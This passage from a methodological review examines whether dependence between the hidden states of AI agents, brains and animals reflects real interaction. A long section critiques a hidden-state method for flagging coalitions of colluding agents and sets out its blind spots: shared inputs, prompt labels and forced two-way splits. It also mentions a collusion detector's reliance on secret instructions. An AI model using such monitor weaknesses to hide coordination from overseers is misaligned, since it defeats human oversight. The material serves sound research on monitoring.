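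The timing of the messages also mattered. On the science questions, a single exchange just before the final answer gave 87.8% accuracy, compared with 80.8% for four earlier exchanges. In the code task, a single late exchange gave only 10.8%, because agent 1 did not receive the request in time to look up the code. A researcher who tested only a late exchange in that task would have concluded that the channel had almost no effect.

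These experiments show that hidden states can carry usable messages when researchers build and train a channel for each task, but not that agents would develop such a channel without that training. The study measured answers and did not measure dependence between the two models' states.

### Replaying a recorded partner

Replaying a recording of A's messages lets them influence B while preventing B from influencing A. Suppose two agents are negotiating, and A lowers its price whenever B objects. The researcher records A's messages in one session, then runs B again with new random draws and sends it the recorded messages on the original schedule. The recorded price falls at the same points whether or not B objects.

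B's objections should help to predict A's later states in live sessions, but not in replayed sessions once the researcher accounts for everything both agents knew beforehand. A reliable difference is evidence that B influences A. The states may still be strongly dependent during a replay, because A's recorded messages affect B and the two sessions share a scenario, so this dependence does not rule out interaction.

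Dependence may fall during a replay because A can no longer adapt to B, or because A's recorded replies no longer make sense. If B's message is about delivery and the recorded reply is about colour, B's state may change simply because the conversation has become incoherent. Using messages that do not directly answer B, such as regular price updates, reduces this problem. To check that the replay itself changes nothing, the researcher can also replay the messages with B's original random draws. B should then behave exactly as it did in the live session, apart from rounding errors.

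### Positive controls

A study that finds no coupling is informative only if its method would have detected coupling if it existed. A researcher can check this with a positive control, by applying the method to two models known to influence each other.

A possible candidate is the system that Flamant, Ghai and Shimizu (2026), in *The Bicameral Model*, built from two frozen copies of a small language model. The primary model reads a problem and writes the answer. The auxiliary model can use a calculator but never receives the text of the problem. As the models run side by side, a trained interface modifies each one's hidden state using the other's:

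$$h_{\text{receiver}} \leftarrow (1-\sigma)\,h_{\text{receiver}} + \sigma f(h_{\text{sender}}).$$

The function $f$ translates the sender's state into a form the receiver can use. The gate $\sigma$ depends on the receiver's state and sets the strength of the coupling between 0 and 1. At 0 the sender's state has no effect on the receiver, and at 1 the translated state replaces the receiver's own.

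| Condition | Accuracy on arithmetic |
|---|---|
| Primary model alone | 37.7% |
| Coupled models with calculator | 95.7% |
| Same models, calculator removed | 29.2% |
| Interface retrained without calculator | 46.2% |
| Interface retrained with the auxiliary model bypassed | 48.2% |

The last row shows that adding a trained interface to the primary model does not explain the improvement. The calculator's results could reach the primary model only through the hidden states. Information also travels from the primary model to the auxiliary model. In a version with larger models and a programming tool, one problem was to find where someone would finish after 139 steps around a circle of 11. The auxiliary model wrote a program containing both numbers, although it had received neither as text.

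Flamant and colleagues tested the coupling mainly by measuring accuracy, but their system would also be useful for testing measures of dependence. A researcher could record both models' states on many problems, with the interface on and off. The auxiliary model should also receive random private text, because its instructions never change and its state might otherwise barely vary when the interface is off. A good measure should be clearly above its baseline with the interface on and close to it with the interface off.

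The researcher should compare states at the same position in the text, because the models advance together one token at a time and could otherwise appear dependent through timing alone. The recording location also matters, because a gate near 1 makes one state almost a copy of the other just after the interface, and even an insensitive measure would detect that dependence. Scaling the transmitted signal down in steps would show the weakest coupling the measure can detect.

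Flamant and colleagues also tested a version that switches the coupling off while the auxiliary model uses the calculator and back on when the result is ready. When they started from interfaces already trained with continuous coupling, this version averaged 93.3% on a separate arithmetic test. Because the times of contact are known, researchers could use it to test whether a method identifies when two models interact.

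A channel designed to pass information between models may fail to do so, as Cheng and colleagues' C2C result shows. Before using any system as a positive control, the researcher should confirm with a tracer that information gets through. The channel does not have to improve performance. The Bicameral Model's coupling lowered accuracy on GSM8K from 50.0% to 36.2%, so the models clearly influenced each other.

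### Stimulating two brains at once

Neuroscientists cannot rerun a brain, or edit the signals between two people as precisely as those between two models. Most hyperscanning studies change how people interact and measure the synchrony between their brains. In *Hyperscanning Alone Cannot Prove Causality. Multibrain Stimulation Can*, Novembre and Iannetti (2021) propose instead using stimulation to impose synchrony on two brains and measuring how the people interact.

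Researchers can apply weak alternating currents through the scalp. In one experiment that Novembre and Iannetti describe, pairs coordinated their finger tapping more accurately when both received 20 Hz currents that rose and fell together over the motor cortex. In another, students learned better when they and their instructor received synchronised 6 Hz currents over a frontal region. Researchers can also use rhythmic sounds, whose effects on brain activity may continue after the sounds stop.

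Stimulation could affect behaviour by changing each brain separately, regardless of synchrony. Comparing currents that rise and fall together with currents where one rises as the other falls helps to rule this out, because each person receives the same kind of stimulation in both conditions and only the relationship between the two currents changes.

Novembre and Iannetti want to decide whether synchrony is a mechanism that helps people interact or a by-product of similar sights, sounds or movements, with no effect of its own. The second view makes claims about both the cause of synchrony and its effects, and multibrain stimulation tests only the claim about its effects.

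The stimulator is a common cause of the synchrony it imposes. If imposed synchrony improves coordination, this shows that synchrony can have effects, but not how it arises in ordinary conversation. Natural synchrony could help people coordinate even if it came entirely from hearing the same sounds. It could also result from one person influencing the other, even if imposed synchrony had no effect.

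Markus and Shamay-Tsoory (2024), in *Hyperscanning*, suggest training people to change their own synchrony. Two people would watch an animated fish that swims faster as their brain activity becomes more closely coupled, and try to speed it up. They acknowledge that good controls for placebo effects and expectations are hard to design, and that no study had shown long-term behavioural change from such training. The fish is also a common input, because both people see it. Control pairs could watch a fish driven by another pair's recording, so that they saw similar movements without feedback on their own coupling.

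The equivalent experiment with AI models would add random vectors to both models' hidden states. In one condition, both models would receive the same vector in each session. In the other, they would receive independent vectors of the same size. Each model would be disturbed equally in both conditions, so a difference in how well they work together would be an effect of the imposed dependence. Researchers can also disrupt activity that trained agents already share, but this too tests the effects of the shared activity, not whether interaction produced it.

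## What does the hidden-coalition experiment establish?

In May 2026, Berg and colleagues reported that they could detect coalitions of AI agents from the mutual information between the agents' hidden states. Their experiment shows that the method can recover groups that a researcher has built into a system. It does not show that the agents in a group were affecting each other when the researchers recorded them, because group members also shared inputs, which could produce the same result.

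### Dividing agents into two groups

The method has three steps:

1. Estimate the mutual information between every pair of agents and enter it in a square table $M$, with zeros on the diagonal.
2. Add up each row to get each agent's total, put these totals on the diagonal of a matrix $D$, and calculate
$$L = I - D^{-1/2} M D^{-1/2},$$
where $I$ is the identity matrix.
3. Find the Fiedler vector of $L$, which is the eigenvector with the second-smallest eigenvalue. It contains one number for each agent. Agents with positive numbers go into one group and agents with negative numbers go into the other.

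This approximates the split that leaves the least mutual information between the two groups without making either group too small. Repeating the procedure inside each group finds smaller groups.

Suppose there are four agents, where agents 1 and 2 have mutual information $w$, agents 3 and 4 also have $w$, and every other pair has $a$. The vector $(1,1,-1,-1)$, which keeps both pairs together, has the eigenvalue $4a/(w+2a)$. The vectors that separate partners have the eigenvalue $(2w+2a)/(w+2a)$. The first eigenvalue is smaller whenever $w$ is larger than $a$, so the method finds the pairs even if the difference is only 1%, provided that the estimates are accurate enough. If $w = a$, the eigenvalues are equal and the split is arbitrary. A clean split therefore does not mean that the dependence within the groups is strong.

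Bailey and Schneider (2026) introduced this procedure in *When Wholes Resist Decomposition* to measure how strongly a system resists being divided. Their score is the fraction of the total mutual information that crosses the split, whereas Berg and colleagues mainly look at who ends up on each side. Bailey and Schneider tested the measure on 50 simulated oscillators that all carried the same signal but had no connections in their equations. Mutual information was close to its maximum for every pair. When the oscillators instead had their own frequencies and starting points, the estimates did not fall to zero, partly because each used only ten time steps.

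### Twelve agents in three groups

In their main experiment, Berg and colleagues divided twelve agents into three groups of four, and each group into two pairs. They trained the agents with REINFORCE, an algorithm that makes rewarded actions more likely. Group members received more reward when more of them chose the group's most common action, and the two members of a pair received a bonus of 0.5 when their actions matched. By episode 5,000, all members of a group chose the same action more than 95% of the time.

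After 20,000 episodes, the researchers estimated the mutual information from a batch of 150 episodes. They sampled eight neurons from each agent, sorted each neuron's activations into eight bins, and averaged the estimates over pairs of neurons from different agents.

The first split kept all three groups whole in four of five training runs. Chance is not a plausible explanation, because only three of the 2,047 ways to divide twelve agents into two sets keep the groups whole. In the fifth run, one agent was on the wrong side. Berg and colleagues also report that further splits recovered all six pairs in every run. This is hard to reconcile with the fifth run, where the first split should already have separated the misplaced agent from its partner. The two results would be compatible if the later splits started from the true groups.

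In a longer version, agents 2 and 4 exchanged groups at episode 10,000 and got new partners. The average reward dipped and then returned to its earlier level. By the end, agents 2 and 4 each had more mutual information with their new group than with their old one. The method recovered the new groups and pairs in all five runs.

Berg and colleagues conclude that the method can track a reorganisation that leaves no lasting sign in behaviour, but the only behavioural measure they compared it with was average reward. After the exchange, agent 2 could earn the most by acting like its new group, so a simple record of which agents chose the same actions would probably have revealed the change too.

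### The negative control

To check that the method does not simply detect similar behaviour, Berg and colleagues trained another twelve agents, divided into three groups. Each group had its own fixed rule, a random linear network that assigned one of four labels to any list of eight numbers, and each agent learned its group's rule separately. The agents exchanged no messages, shared no weights and earned no rewards that depended on one another. When agents in the same group later received the same input, they gave the same answer 98.4% of the time.

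With private inputs, the dependence between hidden states within the two sets that the method picked out was 1.01 times the dependence across them, and the split did not isolate any of the three groups. The groups appeared only when all twelve agents received the same input. Berg and colleagues concluded that the method measures "genuine information-flow coupling, not mere behavioral co-occurrence".

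They supported this with a comparison between hidden states and actions. Two standard clustering methods recovered the three groups perfectly from the agents' actions, which Berg and colleagues count as a false alarm because the agents had never interacted. The split based on hidden states had an adjusted Rand index of 0.22, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the average for random groupings. (If that figure comes from a single two-way split, the highest possible value was 0.52, because two sets cannot match three groups.)

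The comparison changes both the measurement and the inputs, because the researchers recorded actions with shared inputs and hidden states with private ones. The three groups also appeared in the hidden states when the inputs were shared, and the actions would have been as independent as the hidden states if the inputs had been private. The false alarm therefore came from the shared inputs, and a monitor that read hidden states under the same conditions would also have raised it.

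The control clearly shows how much the inputs matter. Estimation bias makes the ratio of 1.01 look slightly more reassuring than it is, because it adds about the same amount to every pair's mutual information and so pulls the ratio towards 1. With 150 episodes and eight bins, it can add about 0.16 nats. Even so, if the rest of each estimate was close to zero, a ratio of 1.01 corresponds to a difference of only about 0.002 nats.

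### What the shared targets can explain

In the main experiment by Berg and colleagues, which used no private inputs, the two members of a pair received the same group target and the same pair target. Agents in the same group but different pairs shared only the group target, and agents in different groups shared no target. The game as described has no channel through which one agent could affect another's state during an episode.

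Without such a channel, two agents' states cannot have more mutual information than their inputs do. If each target has four equally likely values, the limit is 4 bits for agents in the same pair, 2 bits for agents in the same group but different pairs, and zero for agents in different groups. The estimated dependence was also strongest within pairs, weaker between pairs in the same group, and weakest between groups.

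Even untrained agents could produce this pattern. Suppose that a neuron's activation is the sum of three independent, normally distributed parts with equal variance, one from the group target, one from the pair target and one from private noise. Corresponding neurons in the two members of a pair then have a correlation of 0.67 and mutual information of 0.42 bits. For other members of the same group, the values are 0.33 and 0.08 bits, and for agents in different groups both are zero. The method would therefore find the groups and then the pairs.

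Successful coordination does not show that the agents interacted. They could have earned the full reward by always choosing the same action, without using the targets or responding to each other. Their hidden states would still have reflected the targets, because the targets were part of the input.

The exchange of groups has the same problem. If agents 2 and 4 began to receive their new groups' targets at episode 10,000, the dependence between the agents' inputs changed then. The mutual information between their states could therefore have changed before the agents learned to work with their new partners. Measuring it immediately after the exchange, with training paused, would separate the effect of the new inputs from the effect of relearning.

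### The missing comparisons

The positive result and the negative control differ in both the training and the inputs during measurement. Most of the combinations that would separate these two factors are missing:

| Agents | Private inputs | Same input for all twelve | Targets shared within groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Trained separately on the same labels | No groups (ratio 1.01) | Groups visible | Not reported |
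| Trained together | Not reported | Not reported | Groups visible |

The most informative case the experiment did not test is agents that trained together and then receive private inputs. If there is no channel between them, their states must be independent, and the groups should disappear as they did for the agents that trained separately. That would show that the control cannot distinguish the two kinds of training. If the groups remained, the agents must have an unnoticed channel or common cause.

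Testing untrained agents with shared targets would show how much of the pattern comes from the inputs alone. If the groups were as clear as in the trained agents, training would not be needed to explain the result. If the groups appeared only after training, the agents had probably learned to represent the targets more strongly. To find out whether learning together matters, a researcher could compare agents that trained together with agents that trained separately but received the same targets during measurement.

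The agents in the main experiment influenced each other during training, because each one's reward depended on what the others did. Mutual information across episodes of a finished run is a poor way to detect this influence, because the weights are the same in every episode. Comparing many training runs on the same fixed inputs would be a better test. If two partners chose action 1 in some runs and action 3 in others but always matched, the match would have to come from training together or from something else that varied between runs, such as a shared random seed.

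To test for interaction during an episode, the researchers would need agents that can exchange messages. They could then open and close the message channel while the agents receive private inputs.

### Four names in one language model

Berg and colleagues also applied the method to Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with about 600 million parameters. The model read short texts about Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave, and the researchers treated its hidden state at each name as the state of an agent, so the test did not involve separate agents. They recorded layer 14 of 28, used 200 prompts for each condition, and repeated the test with five different sets of prompts.

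The method recovered the teams in all five sets when the prompts described two teams, but found the same division in only one when they described a single team of four. It also recovered the teams when the prompts described who worked with whom without using team labels. When new prompts described a change of teams, the division it found changed to match.

In another test, the labels could conflict with the described interactions. The labels put Alice with Bob and Carol with Dave, while the text described Alice working with Carol, and Bob and Dave each working alone. The table shows how much higher the average mutual information was within each possible division than across it:

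| Prompts | Alice and Bob, Carol and Dave | Alice and Carol, Bob and Dave | Division found in all five sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels and interactions agree | 1.16 | 0.98 | Alice and Bob, Carol and Dave |
| Labels and interactions conflict | 1.15 | 0.98 | Alice and Bob, Carol and Dave |
| Interactions only | 0.93 | 1.19 | Alice and Carol, Bob and Dave |

The split followed the labels whenever the prompt contained them. Berg and colleagues therefore warn that labels in a prompt can hide the interactions the prompt describes. The warning is useful to anyone who monitors agents with assigned team names.

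The last row also shows a weakness of two-way splits. The method groups Bob and Dave together, although the prompts describe both as working alone. It would produce this split even if only Alice and Carol had extra mutual information, because it must also assign the other two to a side. A monitor that treated each side as a coalition would wrongly flag Bob and Dave.

Attention limits the comparison with separate agents because the state at each token in this kind of language model can draw on earlier tokens but not on later ones. In "Team Alpha consists of Alice and Bob", the state at Bob's name can contain information about Alice, but the state at Alice's name can't contain any about Bob. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) describes earlier evidence that language models connect the things mentioned in a clause by gathering information about all of them at the last one.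 In its example, "Tim loves tea", the model can combine the two at "tea" but can't copy "tea" back to "Tim".

Information may therefore pass between teammates' names, but it does so within a single model reading a single text. Two separate agents have no such connection unless one receives a message or hidden state from the other. A researcher could test for this flow of information by preventing the model from attending to a teammate's name. If the split then disappeared, attention between the names would be the probable cause of the split.

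Attention might also explain why labels dominated interactions. If the labels come at the start of the text and the researcher records the state at each name's first mention, the model has not yet read about the interactions, so they cannot affect the recorded states. The result would then reflect the order of the text. If the recorded mention comes after both descriptions, the dominance of labels is more meaningful.

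The prompts also provide common inputs. All four names appear in the same paraphrase, so each name's state can reflect its wording. Teammates tend to appear in the same clause, near the same words. Two names that follow "Team Alpha consists of" may have related states because of this shared wording, in addition to any information about the team.

Some of the dependence comes from a precaution the researchers took. They randomly assigned the four names to the four roles in each prompt so that no name would always belong to the same team. But if Alice has one role, she cannot have another, so the names in any two roles have mutual information of $\ln(4/3) \approx 0.29$ nats.

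For prompts with two teams, the researchers also randomised which team came first. If one team appears in the first sentence, the other must appear in the second, so any state that reveals its own team's position also gives information about the positions of the other three names. This shared variable can add up to 1 bit (0.69 nats) of dependence to every pair. Both precautions affect teammates and non-teammates similarly, so they probably did not create the split. But they can raise total dependence, and single-team prompts had no team order to randomise.

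### How much of the total is bias?

Berg and colleagues report that the total mutual information over the six pairs of names was 1.13 for a single team and 2.58 for two teams. They suggest that the two-team total was higher because those prompts were longer. The randomised order of the teams may also have raised it.

Bias accounts for a substantial part of both totals. With 200 prompts and eight bins per neuron, the expected bias is

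$$\frac{(8-1)(8-1)}{2 \times 200} \approx 0.12 \text{ nats}$$

per pair, or 0.74 nats over six pairs, if the prompts fill all the bins. That is 65% of the total for a single team and 28% of the total for two teams. The true bias is probably a little higher, about 0.14 nats per pair, because 200 prompts are spread over 64 combinations of bins.

These comparisons assume that the totals are in nats. Berg and colleagues cite the software library scikit-learn for their binning, and the library gives its own mutual information estimates in nats, according to its *sklearn.metrics.mutual info score* documentation. If the totals are in bits, the expected bias is 1.06 bits, nearly as large as the total for a single team.

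Bias cannot easily explain why the method found the right teams in all five sets of prompts, because it affects every pair about equally. It also makes the relative difference between teammates and non-teammates look smaller. For the prompts that described two teams, average mutual information was 1.086 times as high between teammates as between non-teammates. Subtracting 0.12 nats from every pair raises this ratio to about 1.12. The Miller–Madow correction, which is commonly used for this bias, requires no additional computation, according to *minet*, which describes software for inferring gene networks. Shuffling the prompts for one name at a time would be a more direct check.

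The effect was consistent across the five sets, but Berg and colleagues acknowledge that it is small and that the strong statistical results come from how little the split varied between sets. They measured how cleanly the Fiedler vector separated the teams, and the average was 0.94 for two teams and 0.30 for a single team. If the vector has length 1, as is usual, the highest possible value for four names is 1. In the four-agent case above, the value is 1 whenever $w$ is even slightly larger than $a$, so a high value does not imply a large effect. All five sets also used the same model and the same families of templates, so they do not show that the result would hold for other models or other kinds of text.

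### Use as a screening tool

Berg and colleagues recommend using the method to flag possible coalitions for researchers to investigate in other ways, and they explicitly reject using it alone to detect collusion or intent. Bailey and Schneider had already proposed a similar use for the original measure and called for experiments that disturb a system to test whether the measure responds to causal influence.

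The method suits this more modest purpose because it needs only recorded states and identifies which agents belong together. The groups can't be identified from the total mutual information alone, which was 3.59, 3.49 and 3.81 in the three tests with labels and interactions, although the division changed completely in the last one. The pairwise estimates contain the same information as the method's output, but a table for 100 agents has 4,950 pairs, and few people could find a group in it by eye.

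The method may simply be grouping agents that read the same things. If half of an operator's agents receive financial news every morning and the other half receive sports results, the method will tend to divide them by news feed. Mohsin and Rahman found a similar reliance on inputs in their best detector of collusion. When they removed the secret instruction, its ability to separate colluders from refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An operator should therefore compare any group the method finds with a list of the prompts, documents and tools its members share.

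Groups that match the list need no further explanation, although their members may still be interacting. An unexpected group may point to a document or channel the operator did not know about. Before investigating, the operator should check that the same group appears in new recordings, since the method always divides the agents into two sets, even when the dependence is uniform. The next step is to intervene on one member's messages.

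## Do interacting AI agents synchronise beyond what they share?

Interaction gives agents more shared inputs, such as a transcript, a view of the same arena or a feedback signal, so their states can become dependent even if neither agent adapts to the other. Evidence that interaction adds dependence beyond what these shared inputs produce is strongest in animals, because researchers have recorded the same individuals together and apart. It is weaker for language models, mainly because the published controls also changed what the models read.

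### Language models in conversation

Zhang and colleagues reported that the hidden states of language models synchronise during social interaction. They paired three Mistral models and three Llama models in all 21 combinations, including each model with a copy of itself. The 450 role-play tasks came from 90 scenarios, such as haggling over a sofa, each with five pairs of characters. Each agent had its own profile and a goal that its partner could not see, and conversations lasted at most eight turns.

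For each pairing, the researchers fitted a linear map from every layer of A to every layer of B. For each of A's $L_A$ layers, they kept the best held-out $R^2$ among B's layers, replaced negative values with zero and took the average:

$$\mathrm{Sync}(A\to B)=\frac{1}{L_A}\sum_{i=1}^{L_A}\max\Big(0,\ \max_j R^2_{ij}\Big).$$

The final score is the average of the two directions. Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 0.46 with a copy of itself and 0.55 with Llama 3 8B. Llama 3 8B scored 0.75 with a copy of itself.

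These scores show strong dependence, but the two models had read almost the same conversation. A speaks first in each turn, so B's prompt contains all the conversation A has read, plus A's latest message. As with any transcript, this text is both a common input and the channel between the agents.

The test data may also have been too similar to the training data. No combination of scenario and characters appeared in both sets, but the same scenario could appear in both with different characters. With a random 80/20 split, more than 99% of test conversations would have a scenario that also appeared in training. The map could then infer the scenario from A's state and predict B's usual state in that scenario. Zhang and colleagues checked for the same problem with pairs of characters by keeping each pair in one set, and the three example scores changed by at most 0.03. Keeping each scenario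 in one set would extend the check to scenarios.

### The passive reader and the time lag

Zhang and colleagues used two controls to show that the score reflects live interaction. In the first, they replaced A with a passive reader that received the same background and transcript but no instructions to reply, and wrote nothing. The scores were significantly lower, which they took as evidence that synchrony requires social engagement.

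This control actually tests the effect of the instructions. The recorded states come from the end of each prompt, before the model writes anything, so they depend only on the prompt. An uninvolved copy of A given A's full prompt, including the instruction to reply, would have the same state as A, and so the same synchrony score with B, even if B never saw a word it wrote. The passive reader's lower score must therefore come from the difference between the prompts. One plausible reason is that A and B were both about to reply in character, while the passive reader was not.

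In the second control, the researchers paired A's state with B's state from one or more turns later, and the scores fell sharply. This is good evidence that the scenario and characters alone don't explain the high scores, because they stay the same throughout a conversation.

But a lag also reduces how much of the transcript the two prompts share. Without a lag, B has read one more message than A. With a lag of one turn, it has read three more, and with two turns, five more. Suppose two models only read a conversation between other people, and each model's state tracks the conversation's mood. After each message, the mood equals 0.8 times its previous value plus a new, independent part, and its variance stays constant. Predicting the second model's state from the first's gives an $R^2$ of 0.64 if the second has read one more message, 0.26 if three more and 0.11 if five more. The score falls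 sharply with the lag, although neither model affects the other.

### Synchrony and social performance

Pairs with higher synchrony scores also did better at the role-play tasks, according to a language model that judged them. Newer models tended to have higher values of both, so Zhang and colleagues adjusted the correlations for two general abilities:

| Pairings | No adjustment | Adjusted for instruction following | Adjusted for long-context reasoning |
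|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral with Mistral (6) | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| Mistral with Llama (9) | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| Llama with Llama (6) | 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.99 |

The paper describes the adjusted correlations as positive and significant. But if each pairing is one data point, the correlation of 0.27 for Llama has a p-value of about 0.66, and the correlation of 0.81 for Mistral has a p-value of about 0.10. These p-values are too low, because each model appears in several pairings and the data points are not independent. The ability to follow instructions may explain most of the correlation for Llama. A model that follows instructions well may also track the conversation more precisely, which would raise its synchrony score without any extra influence from its partner.

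In a further test, each agent named its own emotion at the start of every turn, and Zhang and colleagues hid this label from its partner. They could still partly predict the emotion from the partner's hidden state, and they suggest that the models may be reasoning about each other's minds. But people's words often reveal their emotions, so the hidden state of a model that only read the transcript might predict the emotion equally well. The researchers acknowledge that their results are correlations and that testing for causation requires interventions.

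Averaging over many conversations can also hide how loosely a model's hidden states follow any single one. In *Seeing the Forest for the Trees*, Simhi, Nikankin and colleagues (2026) gave two copies of a model opposing views and let them talk for ten rounds. They trained a linear classifier to tell from a model's state whether it agreed with its partner. In individual conversations, the classifier's signal reversed direction at more than half of the turns and did not reliably follow the models' stated positions. When averaged over conversations, the signal formed a smooth curve that followed the rate of stated agreement.

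That curve is weak evidence of coupling between two particular models. All the conversations began in disagreement, and agreement became more common as they went on. A similar curve, especially one with three adjustable parameters, could fit any signal whose average rises or falls steadily over the rounds.

### Matched pseudo-pairs and replayed partners

Zhang and colleagues could test their result with the recordings they already have. They ran the tasks with three random seeds, so they could pair A's state in one run with B's state at the same turn in another run of the same task. The two states in each pseudo-pair would share a scenario, characters, goals and turn number, but come from different transcripts. If real pairs scored higher than pseudo-pairs, the difference would have to come from something specific to each conversation. Replaying A's recorded messages to B could then show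 how much of the dependence requires A to respond to B.

In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of GPT-5 agents that took turns describing abstract shapes for each other to identify. People who play this game develop short names for the shapes, such as "the dinosaur". For comparison, the researchers created pseudo-pairs by combining rounds from two different pairs that had described the same shape at a similar stage of the game. They counted the turns that contained at least one expression used by both partners.

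The agents' average share was 0.979 in real pairs and 0.982 in pseudo-pairs. For humans, the odds that a turn contained a shared expression were almost seven times as high in real pairs as in pseudo-pairs. Without the pseudo-pairs for comparison, the agents' 0.979 would have looked like strong evidence that they were adapting to each other.

The test could have missed some adaptation by the agents, because their scores were already close to the maximum. Agent turns averaged about 59 tokens, compared with 7 for humans, so almost any two descriptions of a shape would share some words. When Wang and colleagues measured how much shared wording the agents used over time, real pairs used modestly more of it than pseudo-pairs in the middle rounds. The study also compared words rather than hidden states, which might differ even when the words are similar.

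Communication can make agents less alike. In *Embodied Multi-Agent Coordination by Aligning World Models Through Dialogue* (2026), baseline agents that explored without communicating had an overlap of 0.92 in both observations and beliefs by the end of an episode. In one condition with dialogue, the overlap was 0.67 for observations and 0.51 for beliefs. The paper attributes this to hallucinated content in the messages, and reports that dialogue improved alignment when the measure counted only grounded content.

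### Mice and trained agents

Neuroscientists can separate two animals and see whether the dependence between their brains disappears. Zhang, Phi and colleagues (2025), in *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, did this with mice at the University of California, Los Angeles. They recorded individual neurons in the prefrontal cortex of both animals at once. With $X$ and $Y$ as the two tables of activity after subtracting each neuron's average, their method finds weights $u$ and $v$ of length 1 that maximise

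$$u^{\top}X^{\top}Y\,v,$$

which is proportional to the covariance between one weighted sum of neurons in each animal. It then finds further pairs of weights at right angles to the earlier ones. The researchers called a dimension shared if its correlation was higher than in data shuffled over time, and called the remaining activity unique.

Shared activity made up about 30% of the variance in neurons that release GABA, which mostly inhibit other neurons, and about 5% in glutamatergic neurons, which mostly excite them. When a divider separated the mice, no significant shared dimensions remained. Average activity in mice from different pairs was also no more correlated than expected by chance. Shuffling over time can cause false positives in slowly changing recordings, but these should have appeared in the separated mice too.

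The researchers also tested whether the shared activity just reflected similar movements. They tracked both animals and found that coordinated movement made up only 9% of the variation in behaviour. Behaviour explained about 28% of the shared activity in the GABA neurons, and a fifth of that came from movements by the partner that were not coordinated with the animal's own. This is good evidence that each mouse's behaviour affected the other's brain, presumably through the senses. The source of the other 72% is unclear.

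Zhang, Phi and colleagues then trained pairs of artificial agents. A chaser earned rewards for colliding with an explorer, and the explorer earned rewards for reaching new tiles. Each agent had its own recurrent network of 256 units. After training, the two networks had many more shared dimensions than the networks of agents trained without collision rewards and without seeing their partners. To check whether a common view of the arena explained this, the researchers gave agents without collision rewards the same view as the chaser and explorer. These agents still had almost no shared dimensions.

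So a common view is not enough to produce the result, but common input could still explain it. An agent with no reward for collisions gains little from representing its partner's position, even if it can see it. The chaser and the explorer both need to track the distance between them, so training may have made both networks respond strongly to this shared input. The distance also depends on how both agents move, so it can carry influence between them, much as a transcript does. Letting the trained chaser pursue a recording of an explorer would show how much of the dependence requires the explorer to respond.

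In the final experiment, the researchers removed the ten strongest shared dimensions from the chaser's state before it chose each action. The chaser collided with the explorer less often, kept it in view for less of the time and stayed further away. Removing a comparable amount of randomly chosen activity made no significant difference, so the activity in those ten dimensions matters for the chase.

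But the experiment does not show how that activity came to be shared. Suppose the chaser's state contains the explorer's position. The explorer's own state reflects its position too, so the method will classify this part of the chaser's state as shared. Removing it deprives the chaser of the explorer's position, so the chaser would chase badly even if the explorer were a recording that could not react. The comparison with random activity does not rule out this explanation, because random activity probably contains less information about the explorer. Repeating the removal while the chaser pursues a recorded explorer would show whether the effect depends on mutual influence.

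### A model of two bats' brains

Zhang, Rose and Yartsev (2022), in *A unifying mechanism governing inter-brain neural relationship during social interactions*, used a mathematical model to argue for influence between bats' brains. They recorded pairs of bats either together in one chamber or apart in identical chambers. When apart, the bats were alone, heard identical recordings of bat calls or interacted with other partners. The bats' brain activity was strongly correlated when they were together and nearly uncorrelated when they were apart.

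The researchers also compared the average of the two bats' activity with half the difference between them. When the bats were together, the average varied more than the difference and changed more slowly. Their model explains both facts. With $a_1$ and $a_2$ as the two bats' activity and a suitable unit of time,

$$\frac{da_1}{dt}=-C_S a_1+C_I a_2+b_1,\qquad \frac{da_2}{dt}=-C_S a_2+C_I a_1+b_2.$$

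Here $C_S$ pulls each bat's activity back to its baseline, $C_I$ is the strength of the coupling, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ are the effects of each bat's own behaviour. Adding and subtracting the equations gives separate equations for the average $m$ and the half-difference $d$:

$$\frac{dm}{dt}=-(C_S-C_I)\,m+b_m,\qquad \frac{dd}{dt}=-(C_S+C_I)\,d+b_d.$$

Positive coupling weakens the pull on the average, so its fluctuations become larger and slower, and strengthens the pull on the difference, so its fluctuations become smaller and faster. If $C_I$ is half of $C_S$, and behaviour affects the average and the difference equally at every frequency, the average has three times the variance of the difference.

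To test whether the correlation came from similar behaviour, the researchers removed all periods when both bats were doing the same thing. The correlation fell but remained clearly positive. In simulations, it remained when the coupling $C_I$ was positive and disappeared when $C_I$ was zero. They concluded that, within their model, coupling was necessary for the remaining correlation.

A model without coupling can fit just as well. In this model, each bat's activity returns to its baseline at the faster rate $C_S+C_I$, and both bats receive a common signal that fades at the slower rate $C_S-C_I$. The common signal cancels out of the difference between the bats' activity, and with the right strength it makes the average fluctuate exactly as much and as slowly as coupling would. If the fluctuations are normally distributed and the effects of behaviour are equally strong at every frequency,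 the two models produce statistically identical recordings.

The experimental comparisons are therefore better evidence than the fit of the model. Hearing the same calls was evidently not enough to synchronise the bats. Each bat's brain activity still reflected its partner's behaviour after the researchers adjusted for the bat's own behaviour, and did so more strongly when the two were together. Bats in one chamber also share other inputs, such as smells, but a common signal would have to explain this link with the partner's behaviour too.

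### Ten agents with one feedback signal

*Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) reports an experiment in which ten agents exchanged no messages. Each guessed a number from 0 to 50, and the sum of their guesses had to match a hidden target. After each round, every agent learned only whether the sum was too high or too low. The agents did not know the size of the group or what the others had guessed.

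Riedl ran 200 groups of GPT-4.1 agents in each of three conditions. In the plain condition, all agents had the same instructions. In the persona condition, each agent also had its own character. The third condition added an instruction to consider what the others might guess. Riedl analysed the agents' guesses, not their hidden states.

One of the main measures was synergy. Riedl and Rosas (2026), in *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, explain that the information two sources have about a target $Y$ can be divided into four parts:

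$$I(X_1,X_2;Y)=\text{Redundant}+\text{Unique}_1+\text{Unique}_2+\text{Synergistic}.$$

Redundant information about a target can be obtained from either of two sources, unique information from only one of them, and synergistic information only from the two together. Riedl used two agents' current guesses as the sources and their next pair of guesses as the target. If all the agents respond to the feedback in the same way, their guesses are largely redundant, so synergy may seem to show that the agents complement one another.

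But synergy can arise even if every agent follows a fixed rule. The feedback depends on the sum of the guesses, so two guesses together usually predict it better than either does alone. The feedback then affects what both agents guess next. Riedl compared the results with several baselines to find out whether the agents were doing more than this:

- One baseline swapped guesses among agents within each round, which removes lasting differences between agents.
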